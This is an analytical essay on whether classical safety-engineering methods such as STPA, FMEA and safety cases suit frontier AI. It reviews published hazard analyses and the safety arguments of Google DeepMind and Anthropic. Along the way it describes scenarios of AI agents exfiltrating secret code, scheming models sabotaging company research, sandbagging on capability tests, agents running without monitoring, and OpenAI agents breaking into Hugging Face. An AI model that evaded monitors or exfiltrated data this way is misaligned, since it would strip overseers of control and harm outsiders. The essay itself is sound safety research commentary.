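Sujan and colleagues found no empirical proof that rules based on safety cases work better than other rules. They point out that airliners have very few accidents, although regulators certify them without requiring safety cases. This is a good reason not to copy the offshore regulations word for word, but it doesn't support leaving developers unregulated, because airliners also need official approval before they can carry passengers.

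Whether a mandate improves safety depends heavily on who checks the work. Wilkinson, who worked on offshore safety for the Australian government, considers it essential to have a competent, independent regulator with real legal powers. One American critic cited by Sujan and colleagues opposed bringing the British system to the US oil and chemical industries because the US regulator lacked the resources to run it.

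An AI regulator could have the same weakness. Anthropic says there are no well-established organisations yet to review its Risk Reports, and a new office in the Commerce Department would have to compete for experts with the companies it regulated. It would have fewer companies to supervise, though. The offshore regulator accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by the 1995 deadline, whereas only 12 companies had published frontier safety frameworks by early 2026.

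## What hazard analyses of language models have found

Trials of the classical methods should yield little of value if the methods don't suit language models, but useful findings that developers leave unused if the real obstacle is speed, culture or incentives. Since 2022, a few researchers, most of them outside the companies, have published such trials.

A long list of findings is weak evidence that a hazard analysis was useful, because STPA analysts ask four questions about every command and can fill several pages for almost any system. A finding matters more if it is new to the people who run the system and the problem turns out to be real.

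### OpenAI's analysis of Codex

Codex was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on public code so that it could write programs from plain-English descriptions. *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022) describes the hazard analysis of Codex that Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues carried out at OpenAI. They assumed that customers would use the model directly or through a coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot.

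"A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models" begins by testing Codex's abilities, because nobody yet knew what it could do or how it might fail. The tests took a lot of work because an expert had to read and classify the code. Codex did fairly well when a task involved two or three related variables and struggled with four or more. It wrote single functions well if similar ones were common in its training data. It never managed to coordinate processes running at the same time, and it couldn't turn broad requirements, such as those for an aircraft, into a complete program.

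The team next looked for hazards under six headings, covering the model's uses, its alignment, product design, law and regulation, defence and security, and economic and environmental effects. Many of the hazards did not involve a broken part. For example, programmers might trust the model too much to check its work, which the team called "falling asleep at the wheel", or users might unknowingly breach a software licence.

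The team then adapted a US military standard to give hazards a number for severity and a letter for probability. Severity runs from 1, for hazards that could kill someone, to 4, for those that would do no lasting harm. The team widened the usual definitions to cover harms such as manipulation and discrimination. Probability runs from A, for frequent, to E, for improbable. The team often had no data to calculate probabilities, so it used the ability tests to help estimate them.

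The number and letter together determine what the company should do.

| Severity | A: frequent | B: probable | C: occasional | D: remote | E: improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: catastrophic | Stop | Stop | Stop | Managers decide | Review |
| 2: critical | Stop | Stop | Managers decide | Managers decide | Review |
| 3: major | Stop | Managers decide | Managers decide | Review | Review |
| 4: minor | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

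"Stop" means the company should halt operations and fix the problem at once. "Managers decide" means the risk is undesirable and senior managers must accept or reject it. "Review" means the risk is acceptable once managers have looked at it.

One hazard was that Codex would add to a programmer's mistakes. If a programmer asked it to improve code that already contained a bug, Codex could continue in the same style and introduce more defects, and the finished program could expose its users' private data. The team rated this hazard 2B, which means stop. They proposed checking the code with automatic security tools, training the model not to make malicious suggestions, and telling users about its limits. With these controls, they lowered the rating one step to 2C, which lets senior managers decide.

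The lower rating was a forecast. Khlaaf and colleagues proposed using red-teaming and human evaluation to check whether the controls worked, and said the size of the controls' effect was an open question.

### How a rating changes as models improve

Another hazard was that Codex would help people build dangerous systems, such as weapons, that had previously required the resources of a state. The team put this in the worst severity category because people could die. They gave it the lowest probability, for an overall rating of 1E, only because Codex could handle nothing beyond narrow, tightly specified tasks. They expected the risk to grow as models improved.

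With controls, they lowered the rating from 1E to 3E. The table extends their example to more capable models, on the assumption that the controls would always reduce severity by two categories.

| Probability | Without controls | With controls |
|---|---|---|
| Improbable (Codex in 2022) | 1E: review | 3E: review |
| Remote | 1D: managers decide | 3D: review |
| Occasional | 1C: stop | 3C: managers decide |
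| Probable | 1B: stop | 3B: managers decide |
| Frequent | 1A: stop | 3A: stop |

Without controls, an improvement in the model that raised the probability by two steps would turn an acceptable hazard into a reason to halt the product.

The last column is probably too optimistic. The proposed controls would limit how much people could use the model and how complex its programs could be. This could make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make it less deadly, so the controls should reduce probability but not severity. The team may have lowered the severity instead because Codex already had the lowest probability on the scale.

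The reason for rating the hazard E, or improbable, no longer holds, as Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem shows. A company using the same index today would need another reason for that rating, such as good evidence that its model refuses these requests.

The Codex analysis is evidence that people can analyse the hazards of a model with many uses. It also linked each rating to a decision, which a benchmark score doesn't do. Two of the three hazards that the team published in full began with a rating that meant stop. One of the two was that Codex might write code biased against some groups of people.

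But those three rows are a simplified sample. Outsiders can't tell how many hazards the team found, which controls OpenAI adopted, or whether senior managers made the decisions that a 2C rating requires.

No frontier developer appears to have published an equivalent since. The closest document is *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), from the chip-maker NVIDIA, which said it wasn't developing frontier models at the time. The document puts any model with a wide variety of undefined abilities in NVIDIA's highest risk class. A team can move the model down a class by testing it for a well-defined use and then technically restricting it to that use.

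NVIDIA scores each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying its likelihood, its severity and how hard it is to detect and predict. In the one example, disinformation scores 49 at first and 5 after NVIDIA blocks harmful prompts, limits the rate of use and adds a hidden watermark. The example can't come from a real calculation, because no combination of the published scores gives 49 (the nearest is 48). The severity score depends only on how suddenly a hazard begins and how long it lasts, so it doesn't measure how many people get hurt.

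### FMEA and STPA on the same image generator

Text-to-image generators present some of the same problems as language models, since people use them in many ways and their makers can't fully explain how they work. In *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google Research, tried both FMEA and STPA on one of these generators. They interviewed eight people who developed, evaluated or managed image generators and held workshops with 15 artists who used them.

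FMEA and STPA produced lists of similar length. Each method produced 22 entries for preparing the training data. For the stage where engineers combine the generator with filters for adult content, FMEA produced 14 entries and STPA produced 16.

Both methods revealed a problem that the team hadn't seen discussed elsewhere. A filter that removes foreign words from the training data might also remove new English words. Many new words come from marginalised groups, so the finished program could work poorly for artists from those groups.

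Only STPA revealed that the ethics staff might send their filtering requirements to the product team too late. The FMEA missed this because the researchers had listed only the steps by which software filters the data, which don't include messages between teams. For STPA, they had drawn both teams in the control structure and asked what would happen if each command came late.

Each analysis took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, so using both methods on three stages of the product would have taken 60 to 72 hours, plus the interviews and workshops. That is much less than the four person-months outsiders spent reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case. But the same person led the analyses with both methods, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other. No one on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the team describes the work as a proof of concept.

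*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) then applied STPA to an image generator and two medical systems, one that warns doctors of blood poisoning in premature babies and one that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes. All four steps of STPA worked, with some changes.

For the image generator, they found that "use of the demo" was too vague to show which hazards anyone could control, so they looked at how an artist makes and publishes one storyboard. The artist chooses the prompt and decides whether to publish the result, while filters block some content. This approach, like Khlaaf's proposal to assess each use separately, means repeating part of the analysis for each important use.

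They also added a cause of harm that analysts of older machines seldom need to consider: retraining a system or using it in new ways can make its safeguards inadequate. The 1E rating for Codex shows how quickly this can happen. Their material on the image generator seems to come from the same interviews and artists as the earlier study, so it isn't a separate test.

### What Mylius added to an existing safety argument

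Mylius started from a sketch by Korbak and colleagues of a safety case for an AI agent doing research inside an AI company. The agent runs experiments with secret code, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The sketch describes how monitoring and human auditors could prevent the agent from sending the code to outsiders.

Mylius assumed that the company had already identified 18 hazards. Mylius's analysis covered one of them, the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Mylius mapped which people and programs control which others, listed the unsafe control actions, picked four to show a range of problems, and worked out one scenario for each.

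In one scenario, the security team detects an agent trying to steal code but delays shutting it down because the company is rushing to finish an important project. The security staff lack the authority to overrule the research managers, and they persuade themselves that closer monitoring will be enough. The code gets out even though monitoring detected the attempt. A company could prevent this by letting the security team shut the agent down without anyone's permission.

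In another scenario, a human auditor wrongly approves dangerous work and nobody checks the decision. The other two scenarios concern technical faults.

Mylius does not say how many hazards or scenarios STPA added to the original argument. The 18 hazards came from the assumed threat model, so they can't be credited to STPA. Korbak and colleagues hadn't meant their sketch to be exhaustive, so it was bound to have gaps.

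Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of four selected scenarios, with no unstructured analysis of the same system for comparison. An experienced manager in an ordinary workshop might well have thought of the conflict between security and deadlines. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have produced similar results.

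### Methods that analysts rejected for loss of control

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to an imaginary frontier developer whose staff use AI coding agents. They based the company mainly on current laws and on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and assumed that it had substantial safeguards, including automatic monitoring and human review of code. They define loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably limit, check, undo or stop the changes an AI makes inside the company in time to prevent serious harm.

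They rejected several better-known methods before they began. A fault tree starts from a clear unwanted event, but a company might lose control gradually, with no such event and every part working as intended. They thought FMEA less suitable for problems that arise between components.

They also rejected numerical risk estimates. Analysts make these by dividing a disaster into steps, estimating the chance of each and multiplying. If an attacker has a 50% chance of completing the first step, then 10% for the second and 20% for the third, the chance of completing all three is 1%. This can work for cyberattacks, because security experts have catalogued the usual steps and studied attackers for decades. There is no agreed list of steps for loss of control. No such catastrophe has happened, so analysts have no past rate to use, and tests of how readily models misbehave are still too immature for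 them to estimate the chances that way.

Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, give a related reason for preferring STPA. They argue that the older methods worked well for machines with fixed, programmed goals and mostly predictable behaviour, but AI systems can learn and develop new abilities. They tried their own version of STPA on an imaginary intelligence agency that monitors chats with AI agents, and leave open whether it would work for an AI with general abilities like a person's.

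The argument against numerical estimates is convincing, but the argument against fault trees and FMEA is weaker because Carlucci and colleagues didn't try either method. FMEA gave almost as many results as STPA for the image generator. An analyst could also draw a fault tree for "nobody stops a dangerous agent in time" and include a slow decision as one of the causes. A fault tree would help less with a gradual decline that has no clear beginning.

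### Commands without a named owner

Carlucci and colleagues began their analysis with Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), which engineers use when a system exists only as a written plan. Analysts read the plan and list who can give each command, what the command controls, and how the person or program giving it learns the result. If the plan leaves out any of these, they record the gap as a finding.

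Carlucci and colleagues used the companies' safety policies, risk reports and system cards, along with the relevant laws, as the plan. They listed 21 control relationships and found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The public documents contain a lot of detail on monitoring and access controls but much less on who is responsible for the rules behind them, and four important actions had no named owner.

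| Action | What the public documents leave open |
|---|---|
| Maintaining the rules on what a model may access | Who updates the rules as the model gets more access |
| Assessing catastrophic risk from internal use | Who makes the assessment and writes the quarterly summaries required by California |
| Pausing or restricting a model | Who can give the order if the company loses confidence in the model |
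| Reporting safety incidents to the regulator | Who must send the report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent |

The lack of a named person responsible for pausing a model could matter most. If an engineer notices alarming behaviour at night, staff need to know who can order the model stopped. Carlucci and colleagues stress that companies may have given someone this job without saying so publicly, in which case they could close the gap by adding one sentence to their policies.

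The hazard analyses also found no named author for the rules that several automatic safeguards enforce. Reviewers may therefore approve many changes one at a time without anyone considering their combined effect.

Another of their findings looks doubtful. They report that a named official can let the company use a model internally before a full audit, but that no named official can correspondingly restrict its use. Yet their table shows that the same official can restrict how widely the company deploys a model.

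Because the results come from several companies' combined documents, they also don't show which company has which gap. A developer could quickly find its own gaps by applying STECA to its policy, since its staff know who does what.

### Late decisions and slow drift

For their STPA, Carlucci and colleagues diagrammed a simple company with a safety team, a software engineer and a coding agent. They wrote about 250 scenarios with help from a language model, then had another copy of the model group the scenarios into 35 types.

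In one scenario, the safety team orders a dangerous agent to stop, but the order comes too late, perhaps because the warning sat in a queue or the company's decision procedure was too slow. In others, each team assumes that another is dealing with the problem, or staff get so used to false alarms that they ignore a real one. Testing the model alone wouldn't reveal these failures.

Their last method, the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), is meant to find problems that can develop even when everyone does their job acceptably. Analysts list the main activities and how they depend on each other, then ask what happens if several activities vary a little at once.

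Pressure to get more done can weaken several safeguards together, even though each decision could be sensible on its own. Managers might grant more and more exceptions to the access rules over several months. Staff might remove alarms that have never caught anything, while reviewers have to check more AI-written code in the same number of hours. A new model can cause a similar problem overnight if the company has tuned its monitoring to the old one.

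Based on their analysis, Carlucci and colleagues suggest that developers track how many exceptions they have granted, how old those exceptions are, how much AI-written code each reviewer has to check, and how long it takes to act on an alarm. They want developers to publish summaries and give the full figures to an auditor in confidence, because some details could help an attacker.

FRAM analysts are supposed to watch people at work, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, so they can't say whether this drift is happening anywhere. FRAM also assumes that everyone involved is doing their best, which makes it poorly suited to analyzing a model that tries to evade its overseers. Carlucci and colleagues dropped one of their own ideas because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic, and another because it was ordinary software quality management.

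### How much the methods add

Carlucci and colleagues correctly say that all three methods produced findings that tests of a model would have missed. But tests of a model aren't expected to show who is allowed to switch it off, so it would be fairer to compare the three methods with other ways of examining a company.

A checklist is an alternative to STECA that doesn't require drawing a control structure. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the published policies of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The median score is 18%, and even a company that matched the best score on every criterion would get only 54%, so a checklist can also reveal many gaps. STECA may be better at revealing gaps that nobody thought to list, but no one seems to have compared the two methods on the same documents.

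None of these trials had a control group, such as a second team that spent the same number of hours looking for hazards in its usual way. Carlucci and colleagues expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different control structures and find different hazards.

The choice of losses can leave a danger out of the analysis. Mylius included only losses to the AI company itself, such as stolen code, lost revenue and damage to its reputation, because he wanted a short demonstration. Carlucci and colleagues did the same to keep their analysis manageable. But when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the immediate victim was another company. Both lists cover such harm only indirectly, through the developer's legal troubles or reputation. A full analysis would have to include harm to outsiders from the start.

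The trials are also less independent than they appear. Sean Fillingham co-wrote both the 2026 paper with Carlucci and the 2025 paper with Barrett, and both teams thank Mylius for advice. Roel Dobbe, who wants AI developers to adopt system safety, co-wrote the 2024 study of the image generator and the medical systems. People who believe in a method are more likely to try it and perhaps more likely to find its results useful.

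No trial has tested whether acting on the findings prevented harm. Carlucci and colleagues didn't rank the hazards they identified because they had no data on how often such problems occur or how serious they are.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* reports one small example of analysts acting on their findings. The makers of an STPA tool analysed the tool itself and found, for instance, that someone could email a report that still contained errors, and that the tool's governing rules could change between runs. They turned each hazard into a safety constraint and derived rules that the released software enforces. This shows that STPA can improve a product built on a language model when the analysts control the design, but not that a large company would accept findings that delayed a launch.

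The trials therefore weaken the view that the methods don't suit AI, at least for the organisation and software around a model. They give much less support to the idea that developers ignore useful findings, because none of these analysts, apart from the Codex team, is known to have given a frontier developer an analysis of its own language model.

The pilot Mylius proposed would be a better test. The employees running it would need a few weeks to learn STPA if they already worked in system safety. They would interview the people who know the system, write their scenarios and compare them with the hazards the company had already identified. The company would record how much the work cost, how many scenarios were new and how serious they were. Finding hardly any new ones would be much better evidence of poor fit than anyone has produced so far.

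## Safety cases: whether the version adopted for frontier AI is the classical method

Safety cases have spread further in frontier AI than any method of hazard analysis. Google requires them for its most dangerous models, OpenAI describes them as a long-term goal, and Anthropic publishes long structured arguments about risk. If these documents do the job that a safety case does for a railway or a nuclear plant, rather than sharing only its name and layout, frontier developers have already adopted one of the main classical methods. Otherwise, they have adopted very little of classical safety engineering.

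### How safety cases reached AI

Most of this work began with two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues. Both recommended safety cases because other dangerous industries already used them. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in the same year, and Anthropic published sketches of three parts of a safety case for a future, more dangerous class of models.

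Many of these documents use one of two arguments. In an inability argument, the developer claims that a model couldn't cause a certain harm even if it tried, usually because it failed tests of the necessary skills. In a control argument, the developer claims that monitoring and other safeguards would stop the model from causing the harm. The safety case template by Goemans and colleagues, which covers cyberattacks, uses an inability argument. The sketch by Korbak and colleagues that Mylius later analysed uses a control argument.

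Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, point out that AI researchers who adopt safety cases because they worked in other industries also have to adopt the parts that made them work. Otherwise, the experience of those industries gives no reason to trust safety cases for AI.

### Arguments that start after the design is finished

Engineers who begin a safety case early can use it to change the design. Suppose the designers of a train door want to claim that the controller will always detect a passenger in the doorway. While writing the argument, before any door is built, they find that they can't defend the claim with one sensor, because its lens may be dirty. They then add a second sensor of a different kind.

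Feakins and colleagues find little of this in the work on frontier AI. Clymer and colleagues focus on the decision to release a model, though they say developers could adapt their framework to decisions about further training. By the time of release, developers have lost some of their best options for reducing risk. For example, a developer worried about biological weapons could remove some of the relevant material from the training data. Once the model has learned it, the developer has to rely on teaching the model to refuse and filtering its answers.

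They also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for a separate pretraining safety case, because splitting up the process may hide how its stages affect each other. This objection is weaker, because classical safety cases also contain analyses of individual components, which are a problem only if nobody checks how the components fit together.

They also complain that arguments are missing. In the cyberattack template, the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Even if the model failed every test, a reader would need to know why those failures mean that it can't help a skilled attacker with better tools and more time. A reviewer would look for mistakes in that missing explanation.

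The most serious complaint is that the risk assessment behind the safety case is thin or missing. A classical safety case records and defends a search for hazards and the decisions based on it. Clymer and colleagues instead concentrate on catastrophes, defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask what happens to a flaw that hasn't yet caused that much harm. A model that pursues a slightly wrong goal has the same flaw whether the result is a bad summary or a disaster. Railway engineers record a faulty door sensor even if it has caused only minor injuries so far.

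Extinction creates a further problem. If risk is probability multiplied by severity, and extinction counts as infinitely severe, then any probability above zero gives an infinite risk. Feakins and colleagues suggest the British rule, "as low as reasonably practicable", but it doesn't solve this problem. The rule excuses a developer from a safety measure only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Somebody would still have to decide what probability of catastrophe society will accept.

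Feakins and colleagues concede that some classical methods won't transfer. They expect formal methods to be hard to apply to large neural networks, and they note that engineers have long doubted how practical those methods are even for simpler software. Many other quantitative methods may also be hard to apply. They are more hopeful about hazard logs, which record each hazard and who is dealing with it, and about industry standards modelled on integrity levels.

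Their own example is a useful illustration of how a safety case is laid out, but it doesn't show that anyone can complete a classical one for a frontier model. It diagrams an argument that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophic impact. The argument deals with two hazards, hidden misalignment and help with weapons of mass destruction, and lists controls during development, at release and afterwards. An argument that covers only two hazards can't support a claim about every catastrophe, and the evidence comes from published research instead of one company's records for one model.

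Bloomfield and Rushby, who were among the first to propose structured safety cases, attribute the difficulty to the unknown uses of a general-purpose model and the poorly understood network inside it. They think the companies that build products with the model would have to do most of the early steps of the classical process, but they still want developers to try the full process on a few representative uses. They would also like AI researchers to apply safety cases with more scepticism.

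### Google DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability argument for a real model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They argued that even if the model had the wrong goals, it lacked the abilities it would need to cause severe harm by scheming. They didn't try to show that it had the right goals, which would have been much harder.

They considered two abilities. Stealth means acting against the developer's wishes without anyone noticing. Situational awareness means that a model understands what it is and the circumstances in which it is running. Write H for "the model causes severe harm", S for "it has the stealth of a top human" and A for "it has basic situational awareness". The argument is then:

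H ⇒ S and A

not S, or not A

therefore not H

The argument is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities and the model lacks at least one, the model can't cause severe harm. Anyone who disagrees with the conclusion has to dispute one of the first two lines.

Google DeepMind supported the second line with tests of stealth and situational awareness. For the first line, it cited two publications on why a misaligned AI would need situational awareness, and compared AI systems with employees to explain why such an AI would also need stealth. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. The researchers also described how a scheming model might do damage by sabotaging the company's code, research or decisions.

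In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the six outside reviewers praised this argument as unusually explicit. Google DeepMind had stated its claims, released its tests and listed several possible objections to its own argument.

### What the outside reviewers found

The reviewers noticed many of the problems on their first reading, before their structured analysis. For example, the paper never defined "severe harm". In a separate paper, Google DeepMind had described it as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. Nobody can check a claim with an undefined term, even if it is reasonable to want society to define it. The reviewers therefore chose their own threshold of $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident.

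The top claim was also broader than the evidence. The diagram of the argument covered any severe harm from the model, while the text mostly discussed harm from scheming. The abstract called the model "almost certainly incapable", but the diagram left out "almost certainly".

The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the argument covered the language model alone or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and filters. Google DeepMind wrote that the argument applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by any of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. A model that helps a few researchers write reports can do much less damage than one that edits Android's code.

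To fill the gap, the reviewers drew a diagram of a plausible system with 11 components, including the people who set tasks, the people who review the work, the memory, the tools and the safety monitors. Google DeepMind's tests covered only the language model. A language model with little information about its situation may get more from its instructions, retrieved documents or earlier conversations held in memory. An engineer who had drawn this diagram before designing the tests would probably have tested the model in combination with these sources too.

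The first line of the argument turned out to be weak as well. According to the paper, people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the paper cited "threat modelling and examples" in support. The reviewers found neither, only a short paragraph comparing AI systems to employees. They answered with two cases in which ordinary oversight had failed:

- On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital put faulty code into use. Within 45 minutes it had sent more than four million orders into the market, and it lost more than $460 million.
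- On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Estimated losses in the UK alone came to $2 billion or more.

CrowdStrike's loss meets the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but Knight Capital's falls well short of it. Both were accidents, whereas Google DeepMind was concerned with sabotage. It could defend its premise by limiting it to deliberate harm, but it would then need to show that reviewers catch deliberate faults more reliably than accidental ones. That seems doubtful, since a saboteur can make a fault look like a mistake.

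The reviewers next asked how much the test results proved. They used a method from Bloomfield and Rushby's *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which requires analysts to look for counterclaims as well as support. For each piece of evidence, analysts ask whether it would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

For illustration, suppose an analyst initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and that a model without the ability would fail the tests for it 99% of the time. If a model with the ability would fail only 5% of the time, then a failure raises the analyst's confidence that the model lacks the ability to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.05), or about 95%. But a capable model may fail because the tests are too narrow or because it fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If a capable model would fail half the time, the same result raises the analyst's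 confidence only to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.5), or about 66%.

The reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the narrow claim that the model did poorly on those tasks, and only weak support to the claim that it would lack the abilities in actual use. They declined to put real numbers on these judgments because the estimates would have been too subjective. Bloomfield and Rushby describe going from the first claim to the second as the step from "something measured to something useful", and think AI researchers need new theories to justify it.

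Google DeepMind also published no structured list of hazards, no target for how much risk to remove and no estimate of the risk that remained. These omissions would have stood out in an older industry, though some of the documents may exist inside the company. Google DeepMind expected the argument to hold for the model's immediate successors for four months, but based this limit on time rather than on any measured change in ability.

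The reviewers also couldn't establish whether the argument had affected any decision. Google cited the argument in the document it published with the model, but described its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its September 2025 framework. If managers didn't use the argument when deciding how to deploy Gemini, it was research on safety cases rather than adoption of them.

That uncertainty also makes the review somewhat harsh, because the reviewers judged the paper by the standard for a deployment decision, which its writers may never have meant it to meet. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped invent both the method and the notation, so some of the complaints amount to Google DeepMind not having followed Bloomfield's rules. The reviewers also objected that the paper didn't prove the model wasn't sandbagging, though nobody yet knows how to prove that. But the undefined harm, the missing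 system and the weak premise about employees would be faults in any notation.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has gone further in connecting such arguments to its decisions. It began with a trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which covered the models it had deployed by the summer of 2025. The report was practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. It concluded that the risk of a model's autonomous actions leading to catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts and agreed with this conclusion.

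Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to 186 pages by August 2026. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims. The first is that Anthropic's models probably lack strong covert abilities. The company then considers three kinds of misalignment: problems it already knows about, hidden ones that appear only in certain situations, and hidden ones that affect a model's behaviour generally. For each, it argues that serious harm is unlikely, that its safeguards would probably limit the harm, or both. The last two claims are that the company's search for threats was sufficient and that there is little risk of someone deliberately building a misaligned model.

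Anthropic bases its claim that severe, general misalignment is very unlikely on four lines of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. As with safeguards that share a weakness, the combined evidence is much weaker if a model that hides its goals could undermine all four in the same way. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its argument, that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

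The Google DeepMind argument and Anthropic's report differ from a classical safety case in different ways.

| | Classical safety case | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Anthropic, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Begins with the design | Tests of a trained model | Assesses models that already exist |
| System covered | The product, its operators and its surroundings | Unclear; the tests cover the language model | Models, monitoring, code review and isolated environments |
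| Search for hazards | Structured analysis | Three informal descriptions of sabotage | Specific pathways to harm, with a claim that the search was sufficient |
| Upkeep | Revised when the system or its use changes | Expected to hold for four months | New report every three to six months |
| Part in decisions | Supports approval to operate | Unclear | Senior officials judge whether the assessment is adequate |

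Anthropic's report comes closer to the classical method mainly because it covers the company's safeguards as well as the model, so a failure in the safeguards can change the result. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary, Anthropic disclosed that a gap in its filters against known chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for 11 months. The company then revised its earlier assessment of that danger for the worse. It also raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its rating for automated research stayed at "low", but the models now do so well on its best tests that the tests no longer show what the models cannot do.

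Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights another episode from the document, in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic argues in part that monitoring would probably limit the damage from a misaligned model, so a classical analyst would ask how often monitoring is missing and give it less credit as a safeguard.

Outside reviewers have also tested the argument, with varying access. For its review of the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) used its own measurements of the model and evidence that Anthropic hadn't published. The review of the misalignment argument in October was much lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could veto or redact their review,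 but it removed nothing and they didn't change their conclusions.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

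So the reviewers thought that the report, despite its eight claims and long account of safeguards, still depended mostly on the argument that the model was unable to cause harm. Google DeepMind's much shorter paper also depended mostly on this argument, which gets weaker as models improve.

### Doubts in the industries that invented safety cases

Even a safety case that followed every classical rule might not make a system safe. On 2 September 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which should have revealed the danger of leaking fuel reaching hot parts. In the official review of 2009, Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because the type had flown for decades, and that they had merely documented what they already believed.

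Nancy Leveson, who developed STPA, thinks the format encourages this mistake. Because of confirmation bias, people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Leveson wants analysts to try to show that the system is unsafe, which is also the purpose of a hazard analysis. Even Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent much of their careers promoting safety cases, name complacency and confirmation bias as the main hazards of assurance.

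An AI developer is at least as exposed to this bias as the Nimrod's contractors were. Its staff write the argument, its managers want to release the model, and it can point to earlier models that caused no catastrophe. Anthropic uses its experience with earlier models as one of its four lines of evidence against hidden misalignment. This evidence is legitimate, but it resembles the reasoning that misled people about the Nimrod, and it is weakest for a model that can do something its predecessors couldn't.

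Safety engineers have developed some remedies. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, analysts attach doubts, called defeaters, to any step of the argument and must answer each one or openly accept it as a remaining risk. They can also write a counter-case, a structured argument that the system is not safe. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's paper followed Leveson's advice and wrote three counter-cases. In one, they argued that tests of a finished product can't justify a critical decision without evidence about how the company developed the product and how the organisation works.

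Clymer and colleagues had proposed a similar opposing argument in 2024, which they called a risk case. Feakins and colleagues criticise the proposal because Britain's defence ministry had considered risk cases and rejected them, and because the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not to accompany them. This is a fair point about the history of the term, but an opposing argument is a sensible protection against confirmation bias, whatever people call it. Here the AI researchers were closer to good engineering practice than their critics acknowledge.

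Anthropic's report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. An AI reviewer may well notice gaps that tired employees miss, but it can't provide the independence that the classical remedies require, since a misaligned Claude would have a reason to approve a weak argument.

### Whether a flawed argument is better than none

Defenders of the current efforts can fairly say that an imperfect public argument is better than a table of test scores, because it gives outsiders something specific to correct. Readers of test scores alone would never have learned that Google DeepMind's conclusion depended on a belief about employees. Once the company had written that belief down, six outsiders with no access to its internal documents could challenge it. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's argument about automated research didn't support its conclusion, and expected the company to revise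 the public version of its report.

Feakins and colleagues accept much of this. They call the work on AI safety cases a valuable way to think about the risks of releasing a model, and they think its tests could become part of a proper safety case. They also see common ground with Greenblatt, who complains that safety cases distract people from gathering evidence. They read this as a complaint about safety cases done badly. The outside reviewers worried that their own criticism might discourage companies from publishing at all.

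The defence is weaker once somebody relies on the document. The Nimrod would have been no safer without a safety case, but the people responsible for it might have been less confident. A manager who reads that a model "could not cause severe harm" may give it access that the evidence doesn't justify. The danger is greater when the argument looks rigorous, because a manager is less likely to question a diagram with numbered claims than a colleague's opinion.

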